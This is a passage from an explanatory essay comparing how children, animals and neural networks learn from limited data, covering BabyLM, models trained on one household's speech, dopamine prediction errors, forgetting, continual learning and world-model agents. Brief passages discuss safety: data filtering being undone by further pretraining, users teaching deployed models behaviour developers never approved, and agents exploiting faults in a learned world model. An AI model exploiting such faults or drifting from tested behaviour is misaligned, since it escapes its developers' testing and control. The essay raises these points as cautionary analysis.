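Their alternative sends each token through the same block of parameters 16 or 24 times, so the model does more computation per word without gaining room to memorise. With 100 million words, a version with 124 million parameters scored higher than a standard model ten times its size on BLiMP, but lower on the other tests. With 10 million words, the new design had a higher BLiMP score than AMLM-Hard-Decay but a lower average. This is modest evidence that developers can get more out of scarce data by using more computation on it.

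### Putting the lessons in order

Children hear simple sentences before complicated ones. Many BabyLM entrants have tried training models in the same order, a method called curriculum learning. They have sorted the training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity and presented the easy material first. This was again the most popular approach in 2025, but it still hasn't produced consistent gains.

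The likely reason is that these orders reflect what is hard for people. A long sentence strains a toddler's memory, but a Transformer takes in hundreds of tokens at once, and a short sentence with a rare word may be harder for it. Methods that follow the model's own progress work better, though they no longer imitate childhood. Bazin and colleagues report that this kind of ordering makes a substantial difference, for example when it selects text according to its influence on the model's predictions. AMLM-Hard-Decay does something similar with individual words.

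A curriculum can also limit the topics a model reads about, regardless of their order. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large body of educational web text down to 88 billion tokens that contain only what American schools teach up to about age eleven. They trained models with up to 5 billion parameters on this text, and matching models on unfiltered text. Larger size, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and worked examples in the context all improved the models' performance on primary-school material, but none meaningfully improved it on more advanced material.

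The training text here is hundreds of times what a person encounters by adulthood, so the study concerns the content of experience rather than its quantity. The result is encouraging for developers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the pretraining text, since the gap survived several kinds of later training. But these models are small by current standards, and the experiments don't rule out a simpler attack in which someone who has the missing material continues pretraining on it.

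### How childlike the training is

Bazin and colleagues object that BabyLM models train on about as many words as a child hears, but that most of the text is unlike what children hear. By their count, speech to children made up 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's training text. For the 2025 winners on language tasks, the share was zero at 10 million words and 29 per cent at 100 million. The 2024 team took two thirds of its text from educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages written by a large language model. The small model therefore arguably learned indirectly from some of the larger model's training data, which did not count towards its word limit.

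The official corpus wasn't especially suitable for children either. Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on it could produce hate speech. A later analysis found more toxic material in the corpus than in the text used to train BERT, an older and larger model. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026.

The second objection is that models repeat their training data. Ten passes over 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence only once. Bazin and colleagues estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when, according to several studies, they process grammar much as adults do. The organisers originally defended unlimited passes by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. That is plausible, but they offered no evidence that remembering a sentence helps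 a learner as much as hearing it again.

Training on more childlike text doesn't reliably help models learn grammar. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained models on either speech to children or Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found neither source consistently better. In the English results that Bazin and colleagues reproduce, models trained on 4.3 million words of either kind scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test. But they also report a study in which a childlike mixture scored higher, 65 per cent to 49, on a harder grammar test.

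They infer that models and children learn differently, because a model that learned the way children do should respond to childlike input. The inference is suggestive, but it assumes that speech addressed to children matters a great deal to their learning. They acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed, since Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little such speech and still learn to talk.

### One home at a time

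A more faithful experiment would give a model the speech that one child heard, in the order the child heard it. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) have come closest in *The Richness of Experience*. They put cameras and microphones in fifteen American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over each child's first thousand days. In the eight homes they have analysed, software picked out and transcribed 6 to 27 million words spoken near each child. The top of that range works out to about ten million words a year, which is close to Patel's guess.

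They trained a separate model for each child. Its first part, the encoder, receives audio with most of the signal hidden and learns to fill in the gaps. In doing so, it sorts every 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 categories. The second part, the decoder, learns to predict the next category, much as a language model predicts tokens. Both start from random numbers, with no list of English sounds or words.

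Raviv and colleagues train the model one simulated day at a time. Each day it receives new speech, rising from two hours in early infancy to eight hours from fourteen months. It then replays speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones, until it has processed 25 to 40 times the day's amount of new speech. At the end of each week, the researchers test it on the following week's recordings. They count a word as learned once the decoder has confidently predicted nearly all of its sound 15 times.

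The model for a child whom Raviv and colleagues call Coral had learned 38 of the 39 basic sounds of English by about 15 months. The researchers compared vocabularies using a standard checklist of 649 words, on which parents mark the words their child understands. Coral understood 97 at twelve months, and the model's total grew at much the same pace as Coral's. The eight children reached half the list at ages from 12 to 22 months. On average, the fitted curves for model and child reached the same share of the list only 22 days apart.

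### What the match is worth

However, the models did not predict those ages, because Raviv and colleagues adjusted three settings for each child using that child's own vocabulary record. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its parameters, and the age at which the child knew half the list to set when its word learning sped up. They chose the amount of replay that gave the best match. A close fit at the halfway point was therefore partly built in. The models only partly matched the steepness of the children's curves, which these settings controlled less directly.

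The data on the children also has gaps. Parents can misjudge what a baby understands. One child supposedly knew more than 150 words at eight months. Raviv and colleagues stopped collecting comprehension reports at 16 months and used a formula to extend the children's curves beyond that age. For three of the children, they had only enough speech for 14 to 20 months of training, so they extrapolated the model's curve as well.

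The models also did not hear what the children heard. Household recordings are full of echoes, clatter and people talking at once. Raviv and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in a mixture of eight women's voices, one of them resembling the mother's. This removed the noise, but also the natural melody of speech, which may help infants find words. Separating speech from noise is a large part of an infant's task, and here it was done in advance by other AI systems, which had extensive training of their own.

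Despite these limits, a network with no built-in knowledge of English learned the language's sounds, and the sound patterns of thousands of words, from the talk of a single household. But it struggled to learn words at all when it was trained on the same speech only one to five times, instead of 25 or more. Coral's home supplied roughly ten million words a year, so 25 to 30 passes through a year's speech come to 250 to 300 million words. Brains also replay recent experience during sleep, but nobody has shown that they repeat a whole day's conversation two dozen times.

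The network also learned much less well from limited speech than children appear to. When Raviv and colleagues gave it only 30 per cent of Coral's daily speech, about three million words a year, it learned 80 of the 649 words by 24 months. Gilkerson estimates that ordinary American children hear about as little, and most of them learn to talk on time. The comparison is rough because the two studies count words differently and the network's settings suited the full amount of speech. Even so, it suggests that children learn considerably more efficiently than the model.

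### Connecting words to things

When parents tick "cup", they mean that the child knows what a cup is. Coral's model had only learned to predict the sound of the word. Its training included no pictures, or anything else that connected the word with an object.

In 2024 Vong and colleagues at New York University published a study in which they trained a neural network on recordings from a head camera that one child had worn at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of footage, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when a frame and an utterance occurred together and less alike when they didn't. If "ball" often occurs while a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball gradually come to have similar lists.

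Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. When the pictures came from outside the child's home videos, it was right only 35 per cent of the time. The study showed that simple association can connect some words with things in a real child's surroundings, using very little data. But people had already transcribed the speech into separate words, and the model had learned far less than a two-year-old knows.

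More footage has helped only gradually. Long and colleagues collected hundreds of hours of sharper head-camera video from many children for the BabyView dataset. They reported in 2025 that models improved with more of this footage but remained behind models trained on curated collections, especially in vision. Results were also weak in BabyLM's division for text with images, where the only entry in 2025 scored 27 on the visual tests and the best baseline scored 50. The image data that entrants had to use may have held them back.

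### What success would show

These experiments bear on an old dispute. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the rules of grammar from it alone, so they must be born with some of them. His opponents can refute a specific claim of this kind by building a learner without inborn grammar that picks up the rule from what a child hears. The learner doesn't have to resemble a child, since a single working example shows that the speech contains enough information to learn the rule. But it must get no more input than a child does, and it is open to dispute whether a learner that goes through each day's input 25 or more times meets that condition.

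Small models have mostly failed to learn the rules that matter most in the dispute. To turn "The dog can swim" into a question, a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Can the dog swim?", but for "The dog that is barking can swim", the first gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks were trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children, and then on forming questions from sentences where both rules work. When the rules gave different results, a Transformer followed the correct one only 26 per cent of the time, and an older type of network 15 per cent. In other experiments, models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance on such questions.

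Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, and that the failures don't prove it either. A different network might succeed, or the same one might if it could also see and hear what the child does.

Even if a model does succeed, that would not show that children learn in the same way, because different methods can produce the same result. Coral and Coral's model reached similar word counts, but the model was predicting sounds while Coral was learning what people were talking about. To show a shared method, researchers would need to find that models and children make the same mistakes and respond alike to changes in what they hear. The evidence so far suggests that their methods differ, since models need far more repetition, gain little from starting with easier lessons, and tend to learn a rule for questions that children seldom adopt.

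That last difference also matters for AI safety. The networks' rule is a shortcut, like telling oranges from avocados by colour, and a developer who checked every practice sentence would have found nothing wrong.

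## How brains and neural networks change with experience

Learning physically changes a brain, mostly by altering the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, and an artificial network by altering its parameters. The closest match researchers have found between the two is in how rewards drive these changes.

### Learning from surprise

In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on studies of animal behaviour to develop temporal-difference learning, a method by which a program learns to predict reward. At each moment the program has a prediction, V, of the reward still to come. When the next moment arrives, it computes an error:

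error = r + g × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received in between, and g is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things are going better than predicted. The program adds a fraction of the error to V(now) so that it predicts better next time.

Suppose a light comes on and, after a pause, a monkey gets juice worth 1. Suppose also that g is 1, every prediction starts at zero, and each update corrects a prediction by half its error. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at zero.

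| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected, which raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the pause is therefore better than expected, which raises the prediction for the light. Over repeated trials, the error moves back from the juice to the light.

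Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reported in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. Before training, the neurons fired a burst when the monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired when a light came on before the juice, and no longer responded to the juice itself. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

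The formula also explains an older finding called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes a test of whether dopamine causes the learning. When researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons, animals did learn about the added cue.

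Later experiments have complicated the account of the prediction, V, more than that of the error. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) found that rats' dopamine neurons respond to cues that were never paired with a reward, if the rat can infer their value from other things it has learned. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched at random. Their dopamine release best matched errors calculated from beliefs about which option was currently better.

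A finding about timing is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone was followed by sugar water. Mice that heard the tone about once a minute needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice that heard it every ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so mice whose trials were ten times as far apart learned about ten times as much from each one. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule.

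In standard temporal-difference learning, the fraction of each error that the program adds is a free setting that need not depend on the time since the last reward. Burke and colleagues propose that the brain instead learns backwards, by waiting for a reward and then working out what came before it. The dispute is unresolved. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards without a cue weaken a learned association more than extra rewards with a different cue, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would have protected the association.

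The result also complicates comparisons that count learners' experiences, because nine out of ten trials added nothing for the mice trained every minute. A ratio of a language model's training tokens to the words a child hears assumes that spacing makes no difference, though nobody has shown that the mouse result applies to children learning words.

### Deciding which connections to change

Dopamine neurons send much the same signal to large areas of the brain. That signal can indicate that an outcome was better than expected, but not which of the brain's 100 trillion synapses contributed to it. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares identifying those synapses, a problem called credit assignment, to working out which moves won a game of chess.

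Artificial networks use backpropagation to calculate how far gradient descent should shift each parameter. For example, a network might have two connections in a row and an input of 2. The first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit has the value 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The correct output is 2, so the error is 1.

To correct a weight, we multiply the error by how much the output changes per unit change in that weight. For the second weight, this amount is the value of the middle unit, so the result is 1 × 1 = 1. For the first weight, it is the input times the second weight, so the result is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Subtracting a hundredth of each result gives weights of 0.44 and 2.99, and the output falls from 3 to 2.63.

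The correction to the first weight depended on the value of the second. In a deep network, the error passes back through every layer, and at each one the calculation multiplies it by the weights that carried the signal forward.

Brains are unlikely to use exact backpropagation. According to *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), a biologically realistic synapse can change only in response to what is available at that synapse, which doesn't include the strengths of synapses further along. Nerve fibres normally carry signals one way, so the brain would need a return path with exactly matching strengths. This is called the weight transport problem. Animals also learn while they are still seeing and moving, whereas backpropagation, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), can't start until the forward calculation has finished and requires the network to store all its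 activity in the meantime.

Feedback alignment, one group of alternatives, sends the error back through fixed random weights. In the example, the 3 in the first weight's correction might become 0.7, making the correction smaller but still in the right direction. A random weight of −0.7 would at first push in the wrong direction, but in larger networks the forward weights tend to adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Other proposals keep the forward and return weights alike by giving both the same updates. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) objects that this replaces one problem with another, because it is unclear how noisy, irregular neurons could make matching updates.

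Another approach relies on the structure of the neuron. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, each model neuron has a separate compartment for its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. This compartment receives excitation from higher areas and inhibition from neighbouring cells, and the difference between the two serves as a local error.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of learning in which a network's activity first settles into the pattern that learning ought to produce, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and the activity changes as a result. Settling the activity first could reduce how much learning one thing disrupts what the network has already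 learned. Suppose the sight of a dog makes a network predict both barking and fur through a shared unit, and one dog is silent. Backpropagation weakens the connection into the shared unit, which also weakens the prediction of fur. If the activity settles first, other connections can change at the same time and preserve that prediction.

*Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* regards biologically motivated learning methods as proof that credit assignment is possible within biological limits. That is fair for small tasks, but *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which such methods generally struggled beyond simple benchmarks, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds that none yet matches backpropagation in both scale and generality. Rothschild argues that the comparison between AI and people should therefore rest on the more general fact that both learn by gradually correcting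 errors. This is sensible, but it means that a weakness of backpropagation needn't also be a weakness of brains.

### Why new learning erases old

The best-known weakness is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on one task and then another forgets how to do the first. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that weights that solve the new task may not solve the old one, and nothing in the training on the new task makes them solve both.

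A network with only two weights can show how learning a new task disrupts an old one. Suppose task A requires the weights to add up to 2, and training from zero sets both to 1. Task B uses only the first weight and requires it to be 3. Training on B raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so the weights now add up to 4 instead of the 2 that A requires. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training that alternated between them would reach those values. But training on B alone doesn't change the second weight, because B doesn't use it.

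In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) found that people are more prone to this problem than researchers had assumed. About 300 people learned where imaginary plants grew on a circular planet in summer and winter. One rule linked the seasons, for example that the winter position was always 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. Participants then learned a second set of plants, whose rule was either the same, shifted by 30 degrees or shifted by 180 degrees, before returning to the original plants. For each person, the researchers gave the same trials to a simple neural network.

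A similar rule made the second task easier to learn but impaired performance on the first more. After a 30-degree shift, the networks applied the new rule to the old plants, whereas after a 180-degree shift they easily returned to the old rule. This happened because they reused their existing internal representation when the tasks were alike and built a separate one when the tasks differed. People were also an estimated 8 to 31 percentage points more likely to misapply the new rule after the small shift. Some participants kept the tasks apart and forgot little, but they transferred less of what they had learned to the second task.

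### Practising in blocks or mixing tasks

If forgetting comes from training on one thing at a time, mixed practice should help. It usually does for networks, but for people it depends on what they are learning. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) reviews experiments in which people learned categories with a simple rule better when the examples of each category came together in blocks, and learned categories without one better when the examples were mixed.

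In another of these studies, participants learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other. They practised nine of the 25 combinations and then had to place the rest. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people could do this, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice.

Russin and colleagues gave the same task to transformers. One that could learn only by changing its weights forgot the first block while it practised the second. Mixing the examples prevented this, but the network still couldn't place new combinations. The researchers then trained a network on many related tasks until it could learn a new one in context, from examples in its input. This network placed new combinations almost perfectly and learned better from blocked examples than from mixed ones. When the researchers rotated the grid so that neither feature alone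 gave a coordinate, in-context learning failed, the resulting errors led to weight changes, and mixed practice worked better again.

The advantage of blocks arose partly because the related tasks had also come in blocks. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models without that preparation, also did better with blocks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* suggests a different reason why mixing tasks can make people do worse: their sense of which task they are doing changes slowly, so each trial carries over some of the previous task.

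Learning from context and learning by changing weights also compete. If the examples in the context already lead to the right answer, there is little error, so the weights hardly change and the network retains little once the examples are gone. When Russin and colleagues disrupted the network's attention to its context, it learned more slowly but retained more. People who learn with a heavier load on working memory show the same pattern. This competition may partly explain why someone can follow a clear explanation easily but be unable to repeat it a week later.

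### What sleep adds

Brains may do some of the mixing of old and new material themselves. A long-standing theory holds that the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, stores new experiences quickly and then replays them, so that the slower-learning cortex receives both together. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton found that cells in a rat's hippocampus tended to fire together during sleep if they had fired together while the rat explored. In 2009 Girardeau and colleagues disrupted the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and their rats learned a maze more slowly.

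*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* reports a simulation of the benefit. After training on a second task, the model's accuracy on the first fell to 52 per cent, no better than chance. Interspersing simulated sleep with the new training prevented this by shifting synaptic strengths towards values that worked for both tasks. The simulation shows that replay can protect old learning, but the rat experiment is better evidence that animals need replay.

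Engineers do something similar when they mix stored examples with new ones, as Raviv and colleagues did with data from each child's earlier days. DeepMind's 2013 system for playing Atari games also learned by replaying its own past moves. An essay in Asterisk traces this idea partly to research on the hippocampus.

### Using the context or relying on memory

The most direct comparison of people and transformers varied how repetitive their training was. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, showed participants a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven digits, with an eighth picture in the middle. The middle picture matched one in the ring, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that match. Participants didn't know this rule, but they could use feedback to discover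 it or to memorise which digit went with which picture.

The researchers then tested each strategy separately. Only the rule could give the right answer with new pictures, and only memory could give it with a familiar picture surrounded by unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Training | People using the rule | People using memory | Transformers using the rule | Transformers using memory |
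|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86 | 7 | About 100 | About 10 |
| One picture in 92 per cent of trials | 17 | 97 | About 10 | About 100 |

People and transformers switched strategy at about the same level of repetition. The groups of people were almost equally accurate at the end of training, so their accuracy didn't show which strategy they had learned. When half the trials were varied and half repetitive, 34 per cent of people and 62 per cent of transformers learned both strategies.

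But the order of the trials affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied trials first learned the rule better than people who saw them last, and remembered the common pictures just as well. Transformers lost the first strategy as they learned the second, whichever order they were trained in.

Earlier work on transformers alone had found the same trade-off. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reported that moderately skewed training data, with a few common items and many rare ones, let a model learn both in context and in its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can acquire in-context learning and then lose it with further training.

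These matching scores don't establish a shared mechanism, just as the similar word counts of Coral and Coral's model didn't. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur. In this task, too, memorising works well when the same picture keeps recurring, so any learner that can both memorise and learn the general rule might switch between them. Not every network does, though. Two older kinds learned the training trials but never the general rule.

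Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also looked for the steps each learner takes. They blurred the screen and let new participants reveal small parts of it with a mouse. People trained on varied pictures usually found the matching picture and then moved to the digit three steps on. The transformer also combined searching for the match with linking pictures to their digits, but it made all the links at once, whereas people made only the one they needed. On this small task, people and the transformer were somewhat alike in their methods as well as their scores.

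### Learning after release

Continual learning means continuing to learn from new experience without losing old skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems have no built-in ability to do this. Commercial language models generally still lack it as of late 2026.

Developers have several partial solutions. They can replay old data, which requires storing it and using computation to train on it again. They can discourage changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this leaves less room for new learning. Or they can freeze the original network and add a small set of new parameters for each task, but the system then needs a way to choose the right set. In practice, companies mostly collect new data, train an updated model and release it.

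Fixed parameters make a model easier to control because people use the same network that testers examined. If it behaves badly, developers can reproduce the fault. But users' corrections don't last. A user can point out a dangerous mistake and get a better answer, but any copy of the model may repeat the mistake to other users until the developers release a new version.

A model's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed, because it also depends on the model's context. Saved notes can build up over months into a context that nobody tested. A supervisor can read and delete these notes because they are text, but has no comparable way to read a change spread across billions of parameters.

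A model that kept updating its parameters could retain a correction, but each update might also change behavior that had already passed testing. The results of Holton and colleagues suggest that similar tasks interfere with each other most. If so, teaching a model a new exception to a safety rule may put the original rule at more risk than teaching it something unrelated. Users could also teach the model things its developers would never have approved, and copies that learned from different users would come to behave differently, so testing one would reveal little about the others.

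Developers can limit this drift by collecting corrections to train on in batches and repeating the old tests before each release. The tests should include unfamiliar cases, since the picture experiment showed that a learner can score well in training from memory alone. The drawback of this method is that it delays corrections, which matters most when a fault is already doing harm.

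## What prior knowledge and imagined practice contribute

How much a learner gets from an hour of experience depends partly on what it already knows and partly on how much it processes that experience afterwards. Researchers have tested both factors by adding or removing them and measuring the difference.

### Hiding what players know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and angry pink creatures. Players used the arrow keys and were not told the goal. The researchers then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

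| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
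| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But the blocks still stood out, so players knew where to try next. Decoys removed that help too, and slowed players more than losing the pictures had. The general assumption that distinct objects are worth investigating was apparently more useful than knowing what a key is for. Dubey and colleagues note that babies also acquire the general assumptions first. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months, but don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months.

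The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty of the last version, because many players gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

A reinforcement-learning program was tested on smaller versions of the game, since the full game was too hard for the programs of the time. It needed about 4 million inputs to finish. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference, because the program had no prior knowledge of them. But it needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike, because its convolutional network is built to treat things that look alike as alike.

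People finished a similar small game in just under a minute, or about 3,000 inputs. At that rate, the 20 minutes people needed without the visual cues comes to about 60,000 inputs. That is about 65 times fewer than the program needed, and people were playing a larger game. They still knew that things fall and that the right arrow moves a figure to the right. The experiment can't show whether the remaining gap comes from that knowledge or from a better way of learning.

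Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they found any of the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Rewards for curiosity

Dubey and colleagues' game gives a reward only when the player reaches the door, so a program that presses keys at random may never receive one. A standard reinforcement-learning method did not come close to finishing even the small version in 10 million steps. The program that succeeded received an extra reward whenever it wrongly predicted the result of its own action, which drew it towards unfamiliar parts of the game.

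DeepMind's Agent57 used related rewards for novelty. In 2020 it became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, or about 42 years at normal speed.

Some researchers suspect that inborn rewards such as curiosity explain much of people's efficiency. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples well can learn from far fewer of them. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern doubts that children choose well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the sound. These are anecdotes, and repetition may teach a child things that an adult doesn't notice. But Agent57 had a curiosity reward and still needed 42 years of play, which suggests that curiosity mainly helps a learner find rewards it would otherwise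 miss and does less to reduce the practice it needs.

### Practising inside a learned model

A reinforcement learner needs less real play if it can also practise in its imagination. This requires a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds such a model as it plays.

One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers called a state. Another takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the points scored. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates the total reward still to come. Before each decision in an Atari game, the program selects up to eight actions and simulates 16 moves with its model, giving more simulations to the actions that look best. It then plays the chosen move in the real game and compares the result with its prediction.

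Training reduces a weighted sum of four errors:

total error = reward error + action error + 0.25 × value error + 2 × next-state error

The action error measures how much the program's first suggestions differ from the choices it made after searching. The next-state error lets it learn from every moment of play, including the many when it scores nothing. The program also reruns its search on old experience with its improved model, so it can learn from the same real move several times.

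Wang and colleagues allowed the program 100,000 decisions per game, just under two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score across 26 games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. A few very high scores raised the mean, such as 61,810 points on Asterix, where the human scored 8,503. The program beat the human on 15 of the 26 games. On Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points to the human's 69,571, and on Freeway it scored no points.

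When the researchers stopped using imagined moves to re-evaluate old experience, the Asterix score fell to 26,023 with the same amount of real play. But a program can also learn from two hours of play without a world model. A rival program called BBF did so and reached a mean score of 2.25 by using a larger network and training on its stored experience more often.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

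EfficientZero V2 still had to play the real game while it was bad at it, which would be dangerous for a robot or a car. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the agent Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, which included video and every mouse movement and key press. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

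Training had three phases. In the first, Dreamer 4 learned to predict each video frame from the preceding frames and the player's actions. In the second, it learned to imitate the actions people took for a given task, and to predict when they would succeed. In the third, it practised in its imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, and the cycle repeated. Training then made actions more likely if they led to more predicted reward than expected, and penalised the agent for straying too far from what people do.

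Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world, guiding it with a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. It found diamonds in about seven games (0.7 per cent) and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29 per cent. An agent that only imitated people made the pickaxe in 11 per cent, even though it was built on Gemma 3, a Google model with far more pretraining. Imagined practice improved on imitation alone, most of all in the hardest steps, but Dreamer 4 was still much worse than an experienced player.

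*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that found diamonds without any human recordings, in 100 million steps of real play. At the game's 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours, less than the amount of video Dreamer 4 had. Dreamer 4's advance was therefore more in avoiding risky trial and error than in reducing total experience.

The world model also needed few examples of what the controls do. With mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it kept 85 to 100 per cent of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure. This supports the idea that learner drivers benefit from years as passengers and need lessons mostly to connect the controls with a world they already know.

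A world model can also be wrong. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason in its simulations. An agent may learn to exploit such a fault and then fail in the real world, so an agent that performs well in imagination still needs real tests.

### Whether imagined games count

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objects to calling these programs sample-efficient when comparing them with people. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 games on a real board and could imagine the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. EfficientZero V2 imagines 16 moves before each of its 100,000 decisions, for a total of 1.6 million imagined moves, not counting those it imagines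 when it searches old positions again.

People also practice in their imagination, but Byrnes points out that someone replaying a chess game in their head has stopped paying attention to their surroundings, so imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it. Sleep is a partial exception, since rats' brains can replay a run through a maze about 20 times as fast as it happened. Byrnes doubts that fast, unconscious simulation gives people enough extra practice to make up the difference, and nobody has shown that it does.

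A comparison of learning methods should count imagined practice, but an engineer who wants a robot to break fewer plates can reasonably count only the real attempts.

### Practice on meaningless patterns

A prior can be useful without containing facts about the task. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on moving patterns before training them on any text. Each pattern was a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small random network determined how each cell changed based on its neighbours. Every sequence had a different rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from earlier grids.

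After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Even counting the pattern tokens, they were 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast to reach the loss that models without the patterns ended with. Their final perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) was typically 4 to 6 per cent lower. They also did better than models that started with 1.6 billion tokens of extra text, ten times as much.

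Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values after the pattern training to find out which parts carried the benefit. Resetting the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, did the most damage. The models had probably learned from the patterns to look for rules in their context, which is also useful for reading.

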